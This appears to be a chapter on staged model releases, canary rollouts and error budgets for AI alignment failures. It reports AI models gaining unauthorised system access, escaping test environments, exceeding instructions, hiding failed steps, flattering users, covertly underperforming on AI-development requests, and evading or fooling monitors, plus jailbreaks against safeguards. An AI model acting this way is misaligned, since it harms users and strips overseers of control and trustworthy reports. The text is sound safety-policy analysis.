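The security company CrowdStrike showed in July 2024 what can happen without a canary. Its software runs deep inside Windows on customers' computers and receives frequent small files about new attack techniques. CrowdStrike sent out one of these files at 04:09 UTC on July 19, "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

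The file contained faulty data. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* explains that a bug in an automatic checker let it through and CrowdStrike relied on March tests of the file's template. When the software loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows. More than 8 million computers went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

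CrowdStrike withdrew the file within about 80 minutes, but computers that couldn't finish starting up couldn't receive the correction, so people had to repair many of them by hand. It took until July 29 to get about 99% of the Windows machines back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed, and a fault this obvious would have shown within minutes. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists new deployment layers and acceptance checks among the company's fixes.

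AI developers could easily make the same mistake. CrowdStrike treated the file as routine content, as a lab might treat a new system prompt or classifier. It also relied on tests of something similar to what it shipped, as a lab does when it tests one checkpoint and releases another. A staged rollout should therefore cover every change that can alter the model's behaviour, even if the weights stay the same.

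### How long each stage should last

The rule of three also gives a rough length for each stage of an AI release. If people use the new model *u* times a day and the monitors catch a fraction *d* of failures, a stage should last about 3/(*p d u*) days to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens at a rate of *p* per use.

Suppose customers use a model 10 million times a day. The lab sends 0.1% of the traffic to the new version, then 1%, then 10%, and looks for rarer failures at each stage.

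| Share of traffic | Uses a day | Rarest failure to catch | Days, if monitors catch every failure | Days, if they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 | 6 |

The whole rollout takes 9 days with perfect monitors and 18 with weaker ones. If the lab kept the model at 0.1% until it could catch failures of 1 in a million, it would need 300 days even with perfect monitors.

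The canary prevents the most failures when a fault is common. A fault in 1 use in 100 would affect 100 uses a day in the first stage but 100,000 a day after a full release. The canary prevents few failures when the fault occurs in 1 use in a million, because somebody has to encounter the fault before the lab can see it. On average, about three failures happen before the lab has a good chance of noticing, or six if the monitors miss half.

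These lengths assume that a single failure is enough to raise the alarm, which is often untrue because the old model fails too. Suppose the old model hides a failed step in 1 use in 10,000 and the lab wants to know whether the new one does so twice as often. In 160,000 uses, it would expect 16 failures at the old rate and 32 at the doubled rate, about the smallest difference it could reliably distinguish from chance. Collecting that many uses takes 16 days in the first stage but less than two in the second. The lab should therefore use the first stage to look for faults that the old model almost never has, and leave finer comparisons until later.

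Long tasks also set a minimum length for each stage. If some customers give the model tasks that run for four days, a three-day stage ends before any of these tasks has finished. The lab would widen the release without having seen how the model behaves at the end of its longest tasks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users before releasing it, but the results were misleading. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

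OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In the trial, the company compared the versions by users' ratings, preferences and usage, and users seemed to like the new one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went with the test and trial results over their impressions.

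OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial might not have helped, because OpenAI judged the model by the same kind of user ratings it had used in training. It had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model trained to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased.

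A slower rollout would still have limited the damage. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had held the update at 10% of users until Sunday, about 50 million could have received it. This assumes the complaints would have been as noticeable with a tenth of the users, which seems likely because the behaviour was so obvious.

OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the trial looks good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before release. These volunteers would help, but like the staff in Microsoft's ring 0, they might tolerate more faults than other users would.

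### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic released its Mythos models in stages, based on who could be trusted with them. It gave Mythos Preview a limited release on April 7, 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9, 63 days later, it released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly Anthropic had offered a public version after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

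Most of the changes in those 63 days were to the safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch. It also offered outsiders rewards for attacking the new classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The safeguard for biology and chemistry was especially broad, and sent most requests on those subjects to the older Opus 4.8.

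The two months with partners were not a canary in Google's sense, because the partners used Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Fable 5. The partners were also defenders vetted by Anthropic, and Fable's classifiers were new. Their work could show how powerful this class of model was, but not whether the safeguards would stop an attacker among ordinary customers. Anthropic had to learn that through red-teaming before release and monitoring afterwards.

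### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Fable 5 was available for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. On June 12, the company received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models on its list could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

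The company then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

The government ordered this rollback, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's monitoring detected a serious fault. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in calling the finding minor, but the government's testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which supports the company's account.

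The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people very quickly, and that thousands of hours of red-teaming didn't find everything. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days largely because of a disagreement, not settled beforehand, about how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify a withdrawal.

Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak, in a framework it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it unlocks, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily people can find the technique. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparisons are right. A lab could use the same criteria as rollback conditions, provided it sets the thresholds before release, with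 help from someone outside the company.

How much a withdrawal protects the public depends on what other models can do. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year. If so, rolling back one model for misuse gives defenders only months to prepare. The case for rolling back a misaligned model is stronger, because a rival's model may not have the same fault.

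### Where the comparison with software fails

A canary release relies on the developer being able to undo it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do that, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. The developer could first offer the model through its own service, but that would expose few of the faults that appear only after users modify the weights. Even rolling back a hosted model doesn't recover what it has already produced. Customers may have installed code it wrote, and competitors may have collected its answers to train their own models.

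Google's calculation also assumes that harm grows with the share of traffic, which is true of accidents but not of deliberate misuse. Suppose a model has 100 million users, one in 100,000 of whom would use it for a serious attack. A canary of 0.1% has 100,000 users and about a 63% chance of including at least one attacker. The real chance may be higher, because attackers can open many accounts to get in. The lab can limit the canary to people it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then it learns little about how well its safeguards withstand attack.

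Some harms take longer to appear than any reasonable canary would last. A user may become dependent on a chatbot's approval over several weeks. A coding agent may leave a security flaw that nobody exploits until the following year. Microsoft's 24 hours suit faults that show up as errors, but not these slower harms. A lab can look for earlier signs, such as growing daily use by lonely people or weak code in a sample of finished tasks. It should choose these signs before release and keep measuring them after the rollout is complete.

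The hardest faults to catch are those that leave the usual measures unchanged. An agent that hides a failed step still answers promptly, returns no error, and may get a good rating from a customer who believes it. A lab therefore needs monitors that read transcripts from both the canary and the control. It also has to know how often those monitors miss misbehaviour, and to keep the transcripts for long enough. Anthropic requires all traffic on Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, partly to find attacks that spread across many requests, although it has lost goodwill with business customers as a result.

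When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it stated in the system card that the model would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed the secrecy within about two days and apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026). Users were very unlikely to detect the restriction from the model's answers, and people discovered it by reading the documentation. Publishing a full system card on the first day of a rollout can therefore reveal problems that usage figures don't.

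Faults can also depend on how many copies of a model are running. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, says his group's research found that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how they behave together, and that group size can change the outcome. In a 0.1% canary release, the new model mostly interacts with older models and people. Its copies may interact with each other in large numbers only when the rollout is nearly complete.

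### What can wait until after release

A lab can move testing after release if customers can tolerate a few failures and the lab will notice those failures in time to act on them. For a failure rate of 1 in a million, serving 10% of the example's traffic for 3 days can replace 300 days of testing, but about three customers will encounter the fault. That is acceptable if the model garbles a spreadsheet that the customer can restore, but not if it helps someone make a biological weapon.

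| Testing | When to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring rare, minor faults | After release, in stages | Customers' use shows them sooner, and each does little harm |
| Tuning safeguards that block harmless requests | After release, starting from strict settings | Mistakes annoy users but rarely endanger anyone |
| Personality, including sycophancy | Experts before release, monitoring for months afterwards | Some faults are obvious to experts, and others develop with use |
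| Dangerous capabilities | Before anyone outside gets the model | A single malicious user may be enough |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Before general release, and continuously afterwards | Attackers will try at once, and they keep finding new methods |
| Hidden goals and sabotage | Before internal use | Service measures won't show them, and some of the damage is permanent |
| Any serious risk in an open release | Before publishing the weights | Nobody can recall them |

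Anthropic planned to narrow Fable 5's strict safeguards as it learned which harmless requests they blocked. Starting strict is safer because early mistakes then weaken users' answers instead of enabling attacks. But the model's behavior in the first weeks is a poor guide to how it will behave after the lab relaxes the safeguards, so each relaxation needs its own canary release and some new red-teaming.

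The lab needs to test and practise the rollback before release. It has to keep the old model running, with enough computing power to serve every user. Slack found that engineers hesitated to use rollback tools in an emergency unless they had used them often. OpenAI needed a day to restore the old GPT-4o, partly to avoid causing new problems. A lab that needs a day to roll back should keep each stage small enough that it could accept another day of the worst fault it expects.

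Staged release also doesn't justify shipping faults that the lab already knows are severe. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. The concerns included whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI could have given the model to 1% of customers and measured how often it overstepped, but those customers would have borne the risk of a fault that the company had already found.

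## Using error budgets to lengthen or shorten the next period

Once customers have a model, the lab can count its failures and compare them with the number it was prepared to accept. Google's engineers do this for web services, using an error budget to decide when to release new versions and when to stop. An AI lab can use the same method to decide whether its next model needs a longer pre-release period than the last one.

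### How an error budget works

Google's books on site reliability engineering begin with a service target. Engineers pick something users notice, such as whether the service answers a request, and set how often it has to work. They aim for less than 100%. Each step closer costs more, and users eventually can't tell the difference because their own phones and home networks fail more often than the service does.

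The target determines the error budget. Thirty days have 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target permits 43.2 minutes of outage. Engineers also track how fast the service uses up the budget, which Google calls the burn rate. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. If 1% of requests fail instead of 0.1%, the burn rate is 10 and the budget runs out in 3 days.

An error budget has little effect unless everyone has accepted a policy for it beforehand. Under the sample policy in Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the four-week budget, the team has to investigate it and write up the cause.

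The policy settles a dispute that most software companies have. They tend to reward developers for new features and operations engineers for reliability, so the two groups argue over every release, and the more senior or more persuasive side wins. An error budget lets them argue just once, about the target, before anyone knows which release it will delay. After that, a release can go ahead only if some of the budget is left, and neither side can override that. Developers also have a reason to test more, since a bad release uses up budget they wanted for the next one.

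In an AI lab, exit criteria settle part of this dispute before release, but customer use reveals failures too rare for tests to catch. By the rule of three, checking that failures stay below 10 per million sessions takes 300,000 sessions without a failure, which customers may run in a few hours.

### A budget for alignment failures

Alignment failures are harder to recognise than outages, and they vary too much for the lab to count them together as it would minutes of downtime, so it has to sort them by severity first. The classes below are for a hypothetical coding agent, and the numbers are illustrative.

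| Class | Example | Allowed per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Ignores an instruction, and the user notices at once | 1,000 |
| Moderate | Changes files outside its task, and the user can restore them | 10 |
| Major | Permanently deletes a customer's data without permission | 0.5 |
| Grave | Breaks into another organisation's systems | None |

The lab also has to decide what counts as one failure. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of these incidents consisted of four runs against the same target, so the total could be four or seven. Both counts are defensible, but a lab that chooses between them after the event will be tempted to use the lower one.

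Sessions also differ in length. The runs in those incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gives a model far more chances to do harm than a short chat does. Chats and long agent tasks need separate budgets, because if they share one, a surge in chats will make the model look safer. Jailbreaks also need their own count, because a single popular one could exhaust a budget in a day.

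Automated monitors have to check nearly all sessions, with people confirming what they flag, because a small sample would contain too few failures. With 20 million sessions a quarter, a 1% sample would contain about two moderate failures at the permitted rate, too few to distinguish that rate from one twice as high. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring in research uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

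### From overspending to extra days

The fault-finding model used earlier to calculate the best release time can also convert a failure rate into days. Suppose failures in use are proportional to the faults left at release, and testers find a share *b* of the remaining faults each day. To bring the next model down to the permitted rate, the lab should change its pre-release period by

(1/*b*) ln(observed rate/permitted rate) days.

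With *b* = 0.05, a failure rate twice the permitted one adds 14 days, and a rate ten times as high adds 46. Half the permitted rate takes 14 days off. The lab can put the formula into a policy like this one, with a quarter of 91 days:

| Spending on moderate failures | What stops now | Next model's pre-release period |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half the budget in a full quarter | Nothing | Up to 14 days shorter |
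| Between half and all of it in a full quarter | Nothing | As planned |
| More than twice the even pace for two weeks | Wider access and new features | Longer, by the formula |
| The whole budget | All releases except repairs | Longer, by the formula, with a new exit criterion for the fault |

The third row matters because, at the pace of Anthropic's Mythos releases, a full quarter's count would often arrive after the next model had shipped.

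### A worked example

A lab allows 10 moderate failures per million sessions and expects 20 million sessions in the quarter, so its budget is 200 failures. In the two weeks after a release, it confirms 120.

The lab has spent 60% of its budget in 15% of the quarter. At an even pace, it would have had about 31 failures by now, so the burn rate is 3.9. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference if the failures are independent, but they may not be, because one large customer with an unusual setup could account for most of them. Staff should check for a common cause first, since it would also be the quickest to fix.

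The policy requires the lab to stop widening access and adding features. The 80 failures left in the budget would last about nine days at the current rate of 8.6 a day. To make them last until the end of the quarter, the lab has to reduce the rate to about one a day. Even at the permitted average of 2.2 a day, the budget would run out around day 50.

Suppose a repair on day 14 cuts the rate to one failure a day. The lab ends the quarter with 197 failures, just inside its budget. If the same repair takes until day 24, the lab exceeds its budget and releases stop. If the lab counts failures over the past 91 days, the early ones keep it over the limit until about day 101, so a ten-day delay in the repair stops releases for eleven weeks. With a four-week window, a proportional budget of about 62 failures and the same day-24 repair, releases would stop on day 8 and could start again around day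 48. The shorter window stops releases earlier and lets them resume earlier, which suits a lab that releases often.

The lab also lengthens the next model's alignment period. It has seen 39 failures per million sessions, so the formula adds 27 days to the planned 60, for a total of 87. The lab should spend the extra days on new tests built from the 120 failures rather than on repeating the tests that missed them.

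### Failures with no budget

An error budget for grave failures would be impractical to check. If the lab allowed one grave failure per 100 million sessions, it would need 300 million sessions without one to show that it was within the limit, which would take almost four years at 20 million sessions a quarter. A single grave failure could also do permanent damage, so even one has to stop releases.

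A credible near miss should have the same effect. A near miss is credible if the model took the harmful step, or gained the access it needed to do so, and only luck or a last barrier prevented damage. A research model that gets onto the internet through a badly configured network qualifies even if it does nothing there, but a model that describes an attack when asked does not. If nobody can determine within a day whether a near miss is credible, the lab should treat it as credible.

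The stop lasts until the lab has found the cause, someone outside the repair team has tested the repair, and staff have searched older logs for similar events. The rule also has to cover training, testing and internal use, because the best-known incidents of 2026 happened there.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Neither company used an error budget when it paused or delayed work in 2026. The table compares what started and ended each stop.

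| Stop | Trigger | What ended it | Fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause of some training, announced August 18 | A break-in by a model during testing, and signs of Critical cyber ability in Astra | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | The Astra trigger was, the end wasn't |
| OpenAI's halt, September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access | Repairs after AI agents attacked the containment | A rule existed for pausing one activity, but not for a general halt |
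| Anthropic's pause of general releases, November | Misuse classifiers below the standard it wanted | Still in force on November 30 | No published threshold |
| Anthropic's limit on internal use of a model, November | Unfinished testing, and controls that needed strengthening | No published end | No published threshold |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, November | Need for more progress on safety and security | Due for review in January | The date was, the standard of progress wasn't |

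OpenAI stopped some work well before its August announcement. Immediately after the July break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one and let each resume when it met the new controls. The later two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. On August 18, the largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

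OpenAI's framework already covered models at its Critical threshold, but no comparable published rule covered a break-in by a model below it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although OpenAI's own announcement named the incident as one of two developments behind the urgency. The break-in alone would have triggered a rule that set an error budget of zero for grave failures.

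The September halt was harder for outsiders to follow. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI later gave a different trigger and an earlier start. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the halt began on September 20, five days before the public heard of it, after monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error.

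Condon quotes OpenAI as promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that only OpenAI could judge. The halt also included a more concrete test, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI could make this test a written condition for ending the next halt. For example, training could resume after 3,000 varied escape attempts without a success, which would put the success rate of such attempts below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

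OpenAI also decided during the halt to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. An error budget would help if the company had published how often the previous Astra overstepped its instructions, because customers could then see how much better the next version had to be.

Anthropic took a different position in August, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet on July 30 the company had disclosed three of the four incidents of unauthorised access, and 33 days later, on September 1, it released Mythos 5.1. A no-budget rule would have blocked that release until the repairs had passed their tests. Anthropic might still have released the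 model on that date, since the models in those incidents lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have, and a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet.

In November, Anthropic delayed its own work without reporting a new incident as the cause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay in the model's release. But in the passages Johnson quotes from Amodei's essay, Amodei gives no length for the release delay and writes that Anthropic paused general release "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Lifland, responding to the same essay, treats the six weeks as a delay in pretraining the next model. That reading fits Amodei's wording better, so the six weeks probably applied to a training run, while the releases waited for better classifiers.

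Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic softened its earlier commitment to pause. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This condition is very broad, and his essay gives no way to measure it.

### Failures that nobody detects

An error budget only counts failures that somebody notices. If the monitors in the worked example catch half of all moderate failures, the 120 counted failures represent about 240, and the lab has already exceeded its budget. The lab can correct for this by planting known failures in its logs, measuring the share that monitors catch, and dividing the count by that share. Without the correction, a lab that improved its monitors from catching 40% of failures to 80% would double its count and have to delay its next model.

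Some failures are not discovered for months. Anthropic's first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident in that group, dating from January. It had released Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in the meantime, so the discovery came too late to lengthen either model's pre-release period.

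Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else of similar severity. Labs can repeat this two-stage search on old logs whenever their monitors improve.

Monitors can also be fooled. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its live blocking monitors did reliably catch such behaviour. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A lab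 should therefore shorten a pre-release period because of a low count only if outsiders have recently tested the monitors.

### Permitted harm and unreported harm

A lab that releases a model accepts that some failures will happen, whether or not it writes down a number. Writing down a budget of, say, 200 failures at least lets other people object that it is too high. Even within the budget, the lab owes each affected customer a repair. The budget isn't permission to harm 200 people or to ignore a fault the lab knows how to fix.

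The objection is stronger when the failures are concentrated. An outage usually affects many users a little, while 200 alignment failures might all affect one hospital. An average per million sessions would hide this, so the lab also needs a limit for each large customer and each sensitive use. It should let someone outside the company challenge the budget too, because the people who bear the harm had no part in setting it.

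Counting failures also gives staff a reason not to report them. An engineer who knows that one more moderate failure will delay a launch may rate it as minor. The pressure is worst for near misses, because judging one "credible" can stop every release. Public disclosure adds legal risk. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes.

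Labs can reduce this problem by using automated monitors for most of the count and having people who don't work for the launch team classify the failures. A failure that staff knew about and didn't report could count several times when it emerges. In September, OpenAI started a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Its employees can now flag incidents for possible public disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. That is a reasonable start, but the company's leadership appoints the group, so an outside evaluator with access to the logs would be a better judge of a disputed near miss.

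### When the next model is much more capable

Google's policy uses a service's record to decide on changes to that service. The alignment version uses one model's record to set the testing time for the next model, which may have abilities and faults the first one lacked.

Successive models can differ widely in how safely they behave. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 an outlier on the related behaviours, and its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment that severe. A lab that had shortened its testing because the previous model behaved well would have spent less time testing its worst model.

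A lab should therefore treat good and bad records differently. A bad record shows that the lab's tests missed faults, and the same tests will probably miss similar faults in the next model. A good record mostly shows that the old model didn't fail at the tasks customers gave it, but the next model may get harder tasks, more permissions and longer sessions.

A lab can write its policy to allow a shorter period only when the new model is a small step up, as Mythos 5.1 was on Anthropic's capability score. For a larger step, a bad record should still lengthen the planned period, but a good one should not shorten it. The first entries in the new model's own budget then come from its first weeks of closely monitored internal use.
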